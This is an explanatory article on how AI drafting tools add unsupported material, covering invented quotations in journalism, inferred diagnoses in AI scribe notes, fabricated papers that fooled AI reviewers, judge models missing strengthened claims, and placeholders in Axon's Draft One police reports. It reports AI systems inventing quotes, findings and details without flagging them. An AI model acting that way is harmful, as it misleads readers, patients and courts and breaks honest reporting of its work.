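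In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, the reporter said he had been ill and had tried to use an experimental tool to "extract relevant verbatim source material". If his account is right, a shortage of material can't explain the fabricated quotes, because the tool only had to copy existing sentences or indicate that it had found none.

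A third case is Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth that came out in May 2026. Five days later, a *New York Times* reporter phoned to ask for the source of a quotation. Rosenbaum acknowledges in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026) that the book contained 26 quotations that didn't hold up, including one attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher that she had never said.

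Rosenbaum says he wrote the book himself. He used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements. He believes that AI "fixed" some of the quotations during editing, which would make them false even if their meaning survived. The 26 may also include ordinary mistakes, and he reconstructed this explanation after the event. But it is consistent with the experiments on paraphrase and grammar correction, in which models asked to improve a text sometimes changed its claims.

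The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum recalls that false links and references were easy to catch, but that editing missed some of the errors that read smoothly.

All three cases show that invented quotations can get past professional writers and editors at established publishers. They can't show how often this happens, because the public hears only about the quotations that somebody questions. Shambaugh knew he hadn't said the words attributed to him. An anonymous source can't publicly disown a remark, although the quotation that led the *Times* to Rosenbaum was attributed to an anonymous researcher. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list in the trade publication Press Gazette, covers such incidents along with invented authors and breaches of newsrooms' rules on AI. Such a list can't include inventions that went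 unnoticed, or all the articles in which a writer used AI and nothing went wrong.

### What a newsroom study found instead

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, counted how many outputs had no errors. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, about half of them news articles and most of the rest legal documents. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google product that answers from uploaded documents and cites them) five questions each, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments to a detailed question about particular court cases. The tools worked from 10, 100 or 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100.

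One of the researchers read the 40 answers sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them. Hallucinations appeared in 2 of NotebookLM's 15 answers and in 10 of the 25 from the other two tools. The tools date from the summer of 2025. Forty answers on one subject, marked by one person, are too few to give a reliable rate, so the types of error are more informative.

Several of the hallucinations contained fabricated quotations, but most were unsupported characterisations rather than invented names or numbers. A tool would describe an article as "written for a general audience" or a court filing as meant for lawyers, when nothing in the document indicated this. Tools also reported opinions as facts, such as a senator's view at a hearing that TikTok was dangerous. In one of the more serious errors, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy,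 which the document it cited did not mention.

The *Times* reporter's tool attributed words to Poilievre that he hadn't said, while these tools repeated the senator's opinion without attributing it to the senator. Hagar and colleagues advise journalists to check names and figures, and also to check who made each claim and whether the document supports the description of it.

Reported scandals are probably a poor guide to what AI most often adds to journalists' work. People who find an invented quotation attributed to them can complain to the editor, but no particular person has a reason to object when a tool adds that a filing is meant for lawyers or states someone's opinion as fact without attribution.

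## Which additions count as fabrication, and why do reviewers miss them?

Researchers agree that invented details, such as the two litres of water in the pump report, are fabrications. They disagree about additions that a knowledgeable reader would accept as reasonable inferences. For example, Hagar and colleagues counted it as a hallucination when a tool described a court filing as meant for lawyers, even though lawyers are the usual readers of court filings.

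### Diagnoses that the doctor never named

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue for accepting inferences in clinical notes. They work at Augnito, a vendor of clinical documentation software. In their view, a doctor writing a note both records and interprets the conversation, translating everyday words into medical terms and working out a likely diagnosis from the symptoms. A checker who requires an explicit statement for every claim will count this interpretation as hallucination. Developers who then try to lower the hallucination rate may produce notes that leave out necessary reasoning.

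One classification sorts claims into five types: direct statements, paraphrases, inferences, additions with no basis, and contradictions. The first three count as supported and the last two as hallucinated.

To measure the difference, they took 100 anonymised transcripts from several medical specialties, had a model write a note for each, and ran two versions of a judge model on the notes:

1. The strict version marks a claim as hallucinated unless somebody stated it explicitly in the conversation.
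2. The inference-aware version accepts paraphrases, standard summary phrases and anything a trained clinician would reasonably infer. It can also draw on medical dictionaries and drug databases. It must still reject a drug, dose or test that has no basis in the conversation.

The strict judge's mean hallucination rate was 35.2%, and the inference-aware judge's was 9.1%. The human annotators' rate was 10.4%, which Vachhani and colleagues take as evidence that the inference-aware judge is right. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because two reviewers can reach the same average while rejecting different claims. The inference-aware judge also had new instructions and new reference material, so the comparison doesn't show which change lowered the rate.

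In one published example, about a man with burning stomach pain, the strict judge rejected all of the following claims and the inference-aware judge accepted them all.

| Claim | Basis in the conversation |
|---|---|
| The patient takes lisinopril | He takes Zestril, a brand of the same drug |
| He has nausea without emesis | He has felt sick but hasn't vomited |
| He has peptic ulcer disease | His symptoms, and months of daily ibuprofen; the doctor orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers |
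| He is alert and in no acute distress | Nobody mentions this |
| Consider a referral to a specialist if symptoms persist | The doctor asks him to come back in four weeks or sooner |

The two judges disagreed about ten claims in this example, and five of those differ from the conversation only in wording. Few researchers would call "emesis" a fabrication when the patient has talked about vomiting. Some of the nearly fourfold fall therefore comes from correcting an unusually literal judge, and is irrelevant to whether inferences should count as supported.

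### An inference written as a finding

The ulcer is a reasonable inference, but the doctor had made no diagnosis and was still ordering tests. Vachhani and colleagues give "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as an example of an acceptable inference. The note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" under its assessment without the "likely", so the next doctor to read it would think that a colleague had diagnosed an ulcer.

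In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion study to their census of AI scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give an almost identical case as an example of an error. A patient has had chest pain for "maybe a year", and the doctor orders a heart tracing and a stress test. The note records a "12-month history of stable angina". Angina may well be the most likely explanation, but the doctor ordered the tests to find out whether the patient has it. The judge is instructed to check whether a clinician would understand something meaningfully different from the note than the transcript supports. Under that standard, a note can write up "heart sounds clear" as "no murmurs", but it can't state an unconfirmed diagnosis as fact.

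"Alert, in no acute distress" fails the same test. Vachhani and colleagues accept it as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but nobody measures or mentions vital signs in the conversation. The phrase reads as something the doctor observed, like the rash that a scribe recorded as an examination finding after a telephone call.

The same note also contains a more ordinary invention, a "15 pack-year" smoking history. Pack-years are the number of packs smoked per day multiplied by the years of smoking. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years but didn't say how much, so the figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day.

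The accepted inferences also rest on different kinds of evidence. The ulcer is inferred from facts about this patient, such as the ibuprofen and the timing of the pain, while the specialist referral is inferred from what doctors usually do in such cases, and this doctor may not have planned one. A standard that accepts whatever is typical would also accept the shaft seal in the pump report.

Clinicians disagree about such cases. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether documentation errors flagged by an automated check were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of a company's AI notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. Their own census gave rates from 28% to 97% depending on the standard, and they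 treat neither a strict nor a lenient standard as the correct one. They want every rate published with the instructions that produced it.

That advice makes sense for comparing products, but a doctor reading a note still needs to know which statements are observations. Counting inferences as supported is safe only if the note presents them as inferences.

### Explanations that readers want

Summaries of medical research for the general public need additions that go well beyond inference. For *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca each wrote plain-language summaries of 115 clinical trial abstracts. Two senior medical students marked the added material and judged whether it was correct.

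Some additions helped readers. GPT-4 explained whiplash as an injury that happens when the head jerks hard, and Llama-2 replaced "third molars" with "wisdom teeth". Others were harmful. After summarising a trial of morphine injections for arthritic knees, GPT-4 suggested that such an injection could help "granny or grandpa". One abstract described a rat experiment testing whether the drug raloxifene protects bones from diabetes, and Llama-2 wrote that it can.

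At least one addition was wrong in 31.3% of GPT-4's summaries, 38.3% of Llama-2's and 7.0% of Alpaca's. Alpaca did best because it mostly copied the abstract, which left its summaries hard to read. All three models are long out of date, but the trade-off between readability and added errors is still relevant. The students agreed more on whether an addition was correct (0.86) than on whether a sentence was an addition at all (0.65), but the 0.86 covers only the 48 passages that both had marked.

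Human writers also add a lot. In *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), annotators compared 200 abstracts with plain-language summaries by the same researchers. They classed 44% of the 2,740 summary sentences as explanations that introduce new content, and 66% of these could not be checked against the abstract. By the strictest standard, 29% of the sentences the researchers wrote about their own work would count as fabrication.

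You and Guo propose checking sentences that simplify the abstract differently from sentences that add an explanation. A trained classifier first sorts the sentences into these two kinds. The method then turns key phrases in each sentence into questions and looks for the answers. For a simplification, it searches only the abstract, while for an explanation it also searches passages from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. An added remark about what a bronchodilator does can therefore pass if the textbooks confirm it.

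This works for general knowledge, but 42% of the explanatory sentences were about methods or results. A textbook can't confirm how many people took part in a particular trial. The researchers could add such details because they had done the work, just as the basketball reporters knew about Dwight Howard's knee. A model with only the abstract would have to make them up. Similarly, an engineering handbook could support the pump report's remark about worn seals, but not its claims about Tuesday.

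### One changed word in a rewritten passage

Reviewers can also miss an addition that clearly breaks the standard they are applying. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether judge models notice when an edit makes a claim stronger than its source. He took 80 short passages and changed one expression in each, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent" or "some streams" to "all streams". Four judge models then decided whether the new version kept the meaning of the original, under three conditions:

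1. **Bare edit.** Only the planted change separates the two versions.
2. **Rewrite.** The model Gemma 4 31B rewords the rest of the passage but keeps the altered sentence word for word.
3. **Rewrite with checklist.** The judge sees the same rewrite, with an instruction to check each factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency and statement of cause.

A correct judge would reject all the altered passages. The table gives the share that each judge wrongly approved.

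| Judge model | Bare edit | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

On passages with usable verdicts in both conditions, rewriting raised false approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, and the checklist then cut them by 24 to 76 points. No passage showed the opposite effect in either comparison.

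One edit changed "often" to "always" in the source's claim that people often mistake familiarity for understanding. DeepSeek rejected the bare edit but approved the rewrite, calling the change a "minor" shift that didn't alter the overall meaning. When it had the checklist, it rejected the rewrite too. Cases where the judge finds the change but considers it unimportant seem to be the minority, since only 26 of the 166 explanations for wrongly approved rewrites contained both the old and the new wording.

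The rewrites probably changed the meaning in other ways too. A review of 24 found a further possible change of meaning in 20, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole rewrite, including unplanned changes. Those changes should have given the judges more reason to reject the passages, which makes the high approval rates more striking. They may also have made the checklist look more effective, because a judge could reject a passage for a change that Kaliutau hadn't planted.

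The checklist audit included no faithful rewrites, so it could not expose a judge that scored perfectly on the altered passages by rejecting every rewrite. Its only acceptable versions differed from the source by a heading, and GLM rejected 10% of those when it used the checklist. The audit also covers just 80 passages from one rewriting model, and only three of the eight comparisons met the criteria for completeness and accuracy that Kaliutau had set in advance. The direction of the checklist's effect is clear, but its size could differ considerably with another rewriter or with stronger judges.

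All the planted edits strengthened an existing claim, and judges may do better with wholly new material. Fox and colleagues' companion study tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single error. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. With an addition, the judge at least has something to look up in the transcript. However, comparing a note with a corrected version is easier than judging it alone, and clinics don't have a corrected version.

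### Reviewers with nothing to compare

Reviewers of scientific papers usually see only the finished text. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write papers about experiments nobody had run, with made-up data and figures. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers. To help set the acceptance thresholds, the team used 200 real submissions to a leading machine-learning conference with an acceptance rate of about 32%.

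At the stricter threshold, which was meant to reproduce that 32%, the reviewers accepted 32% to 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the writing strategy. At the looser threshold, they accepted 49% to 82%. The most successful strategy was to report extraordinary improvements over earlier methods.

At least one of the three reviewers raised an integrity concern in 31% to 52% of the papers. But when o3 raised such a concern, it still gave an accepting score in 26% to 52% of cases, and o4-mini did so in at least half. The team then required reviewers to check for fabrication. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share that drew a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. Evidently, asking reviewers for a separate verdict on fabrication doesn't make them use it in their scores.

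Asking only about fabrication, without requesting a review, worked little better. Given only that task, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones. A paper with invented results can be as coherent as an honest one, so a reviewer without the data can judge by little except how impressive or suspicious the results look.

These reviewers are now outdated, and GPT-5 was following instructions to deceive them. A model that expands an outline has no such instructions, but its inventions can be just as coherent. A reviewer would also have little reason to question the neutral claims that Miyai and colleagues left out of their main counts. Stronger reviewers with access to code and raw results could check much more.

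### Checking a draft of one's own words

Official guidance on AI scribes relies on the doctor's own knowledge of the consultation. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a review of this guidance, finds that it treats checking by the clinician as the central safeguard. Manitoba's medical regulator, for example, requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI content before it enters a patient's record. The review warns that automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated output, makes this safeguard unreliable.

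An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) supports the warning. Primary-care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, some of which contained planted errors. According to a summary by Epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. They had to check these drafts against a patient's message and record, which is harder than checking an account of a conversation they had just had.

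Clinicians filter out some bad drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to compare 132 AI drafts that clinicians had used with 1,438 that they had discarded. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each and the discarded ones 0.69. Conspicuous mistakes, such as the wrong patient's name, were rarer in the used drafts, but some subtle clinical errors were more common, by at most 1.1 percentage points. That is one or two drafts out of 132, so it is only weak evidence that clinicians miss subtle errors more easily.

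Review works much better for dictation. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Dictation software tries to reproduce the doctor's own words, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. Errors are harder to spot in a generated note because it contains sentences the doctor never spoke, and its errors usually make sense in context.

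*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of people reviewing text made from their own notes. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals in three forms: a rating from 0 to 100, a bulleted list of reasons, and a full paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a new paragraph from one of the three. The participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

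They changed the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, and most of the edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI paragraph to the one they had written, and about half of those times they said it expressed their opinion better.

More than 10,000 other people then read both versions without knowing which was which. On scales of 0 to 100, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Averaged over 20 such scales, the AI text shifted readers' impressions by 10.5 points when the model had only the rating, and by almost as much, 10.2 points, when it had the bullet points. The shift was 4.8 to 6.0 points when the model had the full paragraph.

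A second experiment added warnings, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Participants had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it.

These results measure readers' impressions, and the experiment didn't count added claims. Opinions also differ from factual claims. Someone who agrees with a new argument in the draft can honestly adopt it, so leaving it in isn't necessarily a failure of checking, but the engineer's approval can't make a reported conversation with the site manager true. Still, the experiment shows how rarely people change a fluent draft, even when they have just written out their own view and been explicitly told to correct the draft.

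Reviewers may miss fabrications partly because the text is fluent. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors made substantially fewer edits to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones. The study attributes the difference mainly to qualities of the text such as readability, and much less to what the authors believed about AI. Authors who didn't know where an abstract came from were also more confident in their edits when a model had written it. The AI abstracts may have needed less work, but a reader who edits for style also has less reason to stop at a smooth sentence, even if it is false.

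### What happens after a reviewer misses one

If reviewers miss an addition, it becomes part of the source for whoever writes next. People pass such errors on too. Kaliutau cites a study of health news by Sumner and colleagues (2014), in which 81% of stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, compared with 18% when it hadn't.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this with language models, using the records of 300 hospital admissions from before such models existed. The experiment had four steps:

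1. A model rewords one paragraph in a patient's record without changing its meaning. This version serves as the control.
2. The same model adds a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the record, worded as a possibility that nobody has confirmed or ruled out.
3. A second model reads each version of the whole record and writes a summary of the hospital stay.
4. A judge model checks whether the planted diagnosis appears in the summary of the altered record but not in that of the control.

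The main summarising model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, repeated 24.6% of the planted diagnoses that often occur with the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. For five other open-weight models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. The two models whose summaries the judge had rated most accurate repeated the most planted diagnoses, perhaps because they took in more of the record.

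The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% turned it into a confirmed one. Overall quality scores showed no detectable change, which is unsurprising because they cover a whole summary and the planted diagnosis takes up only a phrase. A hospital monitoring such scores therefore wouldn't notice the planted diagnosis.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the judge model on 22 of them. However, the clinician considered only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses unsupported by the record. The planted diagnoses came from billing codes, and most of the other ten were reasonable possibilities for the patient. Seven of the 14 had reappeared in the summaries, but the team had deliberately picked equal numbers of repeated and unrepeated diagnoses, so this isn't a typical rate. The clinician rated five of those seven as likely to lead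 to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment, even though the summaries presented them only as possibilities.

The summarising models were told to use only the notes and to keep every expression of doubt, and in nearly all these cases they did. The planted diagnosis was in the record, so a checker comparing the summary with the record would find support for it. The same would happen if a model summarised the month's maintenance reports and repeated the claim that the site manager had agreed to run Pump 3 at reduced load.

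## How can invented material be marked, and do writers act on the marks?

A reviewer reading a fluent draft can't tell which claims came from the source. A mark on the unsupported ones would show the reviewer where to look. In the pump report, for example, the model made up the location of the leak. The same sentence could reach the engineer in four forms:

| Form | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
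| Silent invention | The leak was coming from the shaft seal. |
| Placeholder | The leak was coming from [location of leak]. |
| Span mark | The leak was coming from **the shaft seal** (not in notes). |
| Clean text with a list | The leak was coming from the shaft seal. *Below the report:* "Assumption: the notes don't give the location of the leak, so I assumed the shaft seal." |

Leaving invented details unmarked is the simplest option for a model, but it creates the most work for the engineer, who has to check every sentence against what happened on Tuesday.

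The model can leave a placeholder only if it detects that the sentence needs a detail the notes don't contain. The engineer then has to supply the detail or rewrite the sentence. If the engineer forgets, the supervisor receives a report with an obvious gap, which is embarrassing but won't mislead anyone about the seal.

A span mark lets the model offer a guess that the engineer only has to confirm or correct. But the model has to keep track of which words came from the notes and which it supplied. If the engineer does nothing, the guess stays in the report. Pasting the report into a plain-text email could also remove a highlight but keep the invented words.

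A separate list of assumptions keeps the report clean enough to send, but the model has to list every assumption and the engineer has to match each entry to a sentence. The report is also easy to copy without the list.

### What models disclose unprompted

*Wrong with Confidence*, the test of questions with a missing detail, also counts how often models mention the gap without being told to. The models attempted 471 answers to questions such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", and they first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 27 (5.7%). Across all 710 prompts, including those where they asked for clarification instead, they answered without mentioning the gap about 63% of the time.

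The 5.7% figure may be slightly low, because the researchers searched for specific wording and could have missed unusual phrasing. They had also told the models to answer concisely, which discourages explanatory notes.

These were questions, so the figure is only indirect evidence about drafting. A question with one missing name has a single gap, which the model can naturally fill by asking for the name, whereas a request for a 150-word report can have many gaps and implies that the user wants finished prose. But a model that writes a report in a chat can also add a note below it. The AI scribes that wrote up examinations nobody had carried out show that drafting tools do invent findings without flagging them, but an audit that collects errors can't show how often such tools handle a gap properly.

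Models also differ widely in how they treat missing information. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions, a quarter of which asked for a value that the researchers had removed from an accompanying document. The models' overall scores for admitting the limits of their knowledge ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Nearly all of them could reliably find information that a document did contain, so reading ability doesn't explain the differences. The scores also cover questions about made-up subjects, recent events and obscure facts, and they partly measure how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so they don't show how often a model invents information missing from a document.

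Instructions change this behaviour a great deal, as seen when Usman's forms allowed the answer "insufficient evidence". At least one widely used drafting tool has such an instruction built in.

### Draft One and its gaps

Axon, the American company that makes the Taser and police body cameras, also makes Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio. The software transcribes the recording, and a language model from OpenAI turns the transcript into a first-person narrative for the officer to edit and sign. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Axon, reported in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* that 326 police agencies were piloting the system.

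Draft One's model doesn't receive the video, so it lacks any detail that nobody said aloud. Axon explains in *A closer look at Draft One* that it instructs the model to write an [INSERT] statement wherever a detail seems necessary but is missing from the input, such as a suspect's height.

Axon's *Study Overview* reproduces a sample draft about a driver who was speeding in a school zone. The draft is about 250 words long and has seven placeholders. One is for how the officer measured the car's speed, and another is for why the driver received a warning instead of a fine. A prosecutor might well need both details. Others are for details that may not exist, such as "any anomalies" in the driving licence. An officer who noticed no anomalies can only delete that placeholder, so a deletion isn't always a sign of carelessness.

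The sample also contains unmarked statements that an audio recording might not support. In the draft, the officer returns the licence "after a brief check", and the next sentence is a gap for what checks the officer made. Both people leave "without further incident", and a gap follows for anything else the officer did. Without the transcript, nobody can tell whether the officer said these things aloud, but they are typical phrases in traffic stop reports, like "alert, in no acute distress" in clinical notes. A model that leaves a gap for a missing fact may still fill in the routine wording around it.

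Draft One also links the length of a report to the amount of source material. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), officers choose between a short draft of around 200 words, a standard one of 300 to 500 and a detailed one of 600 to 800. If the transcript is brief, on-screen messages show which lengths are suitable. Officers can still make the finished draft longer, but Axon advises keeping to the recommended length. Matching length to source material addresses the shortfall in the pump example, where the engineer asked for 150 words but supplied enough facts for about 50.

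Before writing the draft, the software also uses the transcript to suggest details that the officer could add. The officer can type or dictate them, or skip this step. This step may prevent more invention than the gaps do, because more source material greatly reduced errors when AI agents rebuilt research papers from overviews. However, Axon doesn't store the officer's additions, and the log records only that the officer made some. A lawyer therefore can't check whether a statement with no basis in the recording came from the officer's additions or from the model.

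### What happens to a gap

Officers can't submit a report that still contains an [INSERT] statement, but they can delete the statement instead of supplying the detail. Axon's descriptions differ on whether this is allowed. *A closer look at Draft One* says that officers must fill in the blanks, but according to the launch description quoted by Police Magazine, they could either add information or remove the placeholder. The current guide explains how the software treats a removed placeholder when it measures an officer's edits, which confirms that removal is possible.

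In a 2025 investigation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the placeholders "can be quickly deleted".

In Axon's sample, each gap is a separate sentence, so deleting one would leave no trace in the text. Without the gap about measuring speed, the report moves smoothly from the speed limit to the driver's admission. A gap inside a sentence is harder to ignore. If the engineer deletes the bracketed text from "The leak was coming from [location of leak]", the sentence is obviously unfinished.

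Still, if the officer deletes the placeholder without filling it in, the report is incomplete rather than fabricated, because the placeholder kept the model from inventing how the speed was measured.

Axon offers police agencies two further checks, both optional:

1. **Minimum edits.** The agency can require officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words, or merely recommend it. Deleting an [INSERT] statement doesn't count towards the total, but replacing it with new text does. Moving words around counts too, so an officer could reach the threshold without checking a single fact.
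2. **Planted errors.** The software can add absurd sentences that the officer has to remove, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. This shows whether the officer has looked through the draft for nonsense. It is a poor test of whether they would notice a plausible mistake.

Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most agencies had declined the planted errors. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes this use of AI. He doubts that officers will review drafts carefully enough to catch the model's errors. He also warns that reading an account of an event can alter a person's memory of it. That is an argument for placeholders over marked guesses, because a blank doesn't suggest an answer.

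Officers can also save time by deleting a gap instead of filling it in. Axon sells Draft One largely on speed, and officers in the survey by Kulkarni and colleagues estimated that it saved them about 22 minutes per report. In the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), the criminologist Ian Adams describes his randomised trial at one police department, which found no time saving, although about half the officers who had used the tool in the trial believed it had saved them time. If careful editing takes up the time saved on drafting, officers who want the promised saving have to edit less.

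### Two comparisons of finished reports

Axon has published its own comparison of 59 reports written with Draft One and 59 written without it, all from agencies that had agreed to share data with the company. Twenty-four outside experts in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion rated the reports from 1 to 5 on five qualities, without knowing which had involved AI. Two experts read each report.

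The Draft One reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). Scores for completeness, neutrality and objectivity were about the same. Both differences are modest, and neither would remain statistically significant after a simple correction for testing five qualities, unless Axon had already applied one.

Axon attributes the results partly to its efforts to stop the model from speculating, which it believes keep the reports factual. The study didn't test this. None of the five scales involved checking a report against the recording, and officers had already edited the Draft One reports. A report could have received top scores even if it contained an invented detail or its author had deleted every gap without filling it in.

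In an independent comparison, Adams and colleagues asked 92 experienced police supervisors to assess 80 reports from the randomised trial, also without knowing which ones had involved AI. According to an ACLU summary, 20 of the reports came from Draft One. Supervisors found no overall difference in quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. The estimated difference would move a typical report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile. These ratings reflect the supervisors' impressions of accuracy rather than a count of false statements, and the result is statistically fragile for the same reason as Axon's.

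The supervisors also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, which Adams and colleagues attribute to the tool's reliance on the transcript. The supervisors still approved both kinds of report at the same rate, about 22%. Officers may have made the reports less complete by deleting marked gaps instead of filling them, or they may have overlooked missing details that the model hadn't marked. Either way, a supervisor who sees only the finished report can't tell where the gaps were.

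### A label for the whole report

Once an officer has edited a draft, readers can't tell whether the officer or the model wrote a given sentence. For example, EFF describes a report that says a suspect "made a threatening gesture". The officer may have seen the gesture and added it, or the model may have guessed it from the conversation. At the time EFF published its investigation, Draft One deleted the original draft as soon as the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because keeping drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for police agencies and prosecutors.

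California has since made agencies keep them. Local News Matters reports that the new rules, known as SB 524, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, they apply to any official police report written wholly or partly with AI:

- The report must name every AI program used and carry the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
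- The officer must sign it to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are correct.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings it worked from.

The law doesn't require marks on individual passages. A report can carry the same statement whether the model only tidied the officer's dictation or wrote every sentence. A defence lawyer can therefore learn from the statement that the model may have written some of the report, but not which parts.

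The stored draft is more useful because comparing it with the final report shows what the officer changed, and comparing it with the recording shows which of the model's statements lack support. Someone has to make these comparisons for each report. The law requires the material for them to be kept, but not the extra details that officers type or dictate into Draft One, so some statements will remain impossible to trace.

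Axon has added a setting that stores original drafts, which answers part of EFF's objection. The setting is off by default and keeps only the version the officer saw before editing. An agency that turned it on could count how many placeholders its officers filled in and how many they deleted. Those counts would be much better evidence of whether officers act on placeholders than either comparison of finished reports.

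Stanley suggests instead that officers dictate their own account, that software transcribe and lightly tidy it, and that the agency keep the audio. Every statement in the report would then have a checkable source. Adams similarly recommends that officers start from their own notes or outline and edit every sentence of the AI's version. Draft One can already work from an officer's dictation alone, but it doesn't keep the dictation.

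### Warnings on individual edits

In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) tested marks on individual claims. They built InkSync, a text editor in which GPT-4 suggests changes that the writer can accept or dismiss one at a time. The model also has to indicate whether each change adds information that isn't in the document. The idea is that a model can usually identify a new claim even if it can't determine whether the claim is false.

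The researchers checked 200 suggestions by hand, half flagged as new information and half not. They agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5%, and the five disagreements were borderline cases. GPT-4 is an old model, so detecting additions in short edits has been feasible for years. InkSync deliberately breaks its changes into small pieces, and additions are harder to detect when a whole page is rewritten.

InkSync uses the flag in three steps:

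1. **Warn.** A suggestion with new information carries a notice that the information is unverified.
2. **Verify.** The writer can ask for suggested web searches to check the claim, and can then label it as verified, incorrect or uncertain.
3. **Audit.** After editing, the writer or a second person opens a view that highlights all the surviving AI text. New information appears in yellow and other changes in grey.

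In the first study, which did not include the warnings, 52 people customised emails from a fictional travel agency. Those who had all of InkSync's editing tools left fewer than half as many typos and informal phrases as people editing by hand (5.2 against 12.9 per email) and included more personal recommendations (4.9 against 2.9). But major factual errors, such as a suggestion to visit a permanently closed zoo, appeared in 14.8% of the emails written with a chat tool and 6% of those written without one.

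The second study tested the warnings on 35 people. The researchers told GPT-4 to insert subtle mistakes into about half of its suggestions so that there would be errors to find. The destinations were Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the American participants were unlikely to know well. Participants kept 23.4% of the false suggestions out of their emails without warnings, and 43.5% with the warnings and suggested searches.

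The warnings nearly doubled the rate, but participants still accepted more than half of the false suggestions. Lack of time was probably one reason. They received about six suggestions per email and checked about two. Checking one took 44 seconds on average, so checking all six would have taken about four and a half of the five minutes they had to finish.

Other participants then audited some of the emails, with five minutes just for checking. For emails written with the warnings on, editing and auditing together prevented or caught 73% of the errors. The auditors therefore found roughly half of the errors the writers had let through. A separate check of the highlighted text evidently helps, even after the writer has seen the warnings.

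The experiment can't show how much the warning contributed, because it always came with the suggested searches. Participants also seem to have edited first without the warnings and then with them, so some of the improvement may reflect practice or growing suspicion. The false claims were about tourist attractions, so anyone could check them online. A web search couldn't verify the invented claims in the pump report, but the engineer could check a marked one from memory in a few seconds.

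Röttger and colleagues' general warnings about AI text had no reliable effect on how often people edited it. InkSync attached its warnings to particular claims and offered a way to check them. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly, but a writer who sees a warning about a particular claim at least knows what to check.

### Errors in unmarked text

Marks could make readers less careful with unmarked text. If the model highlights the shaft seal and the two litres of water, the engineer may assume that the rest of the report came from the notes and miss that the conversation with the site manager was also invented.

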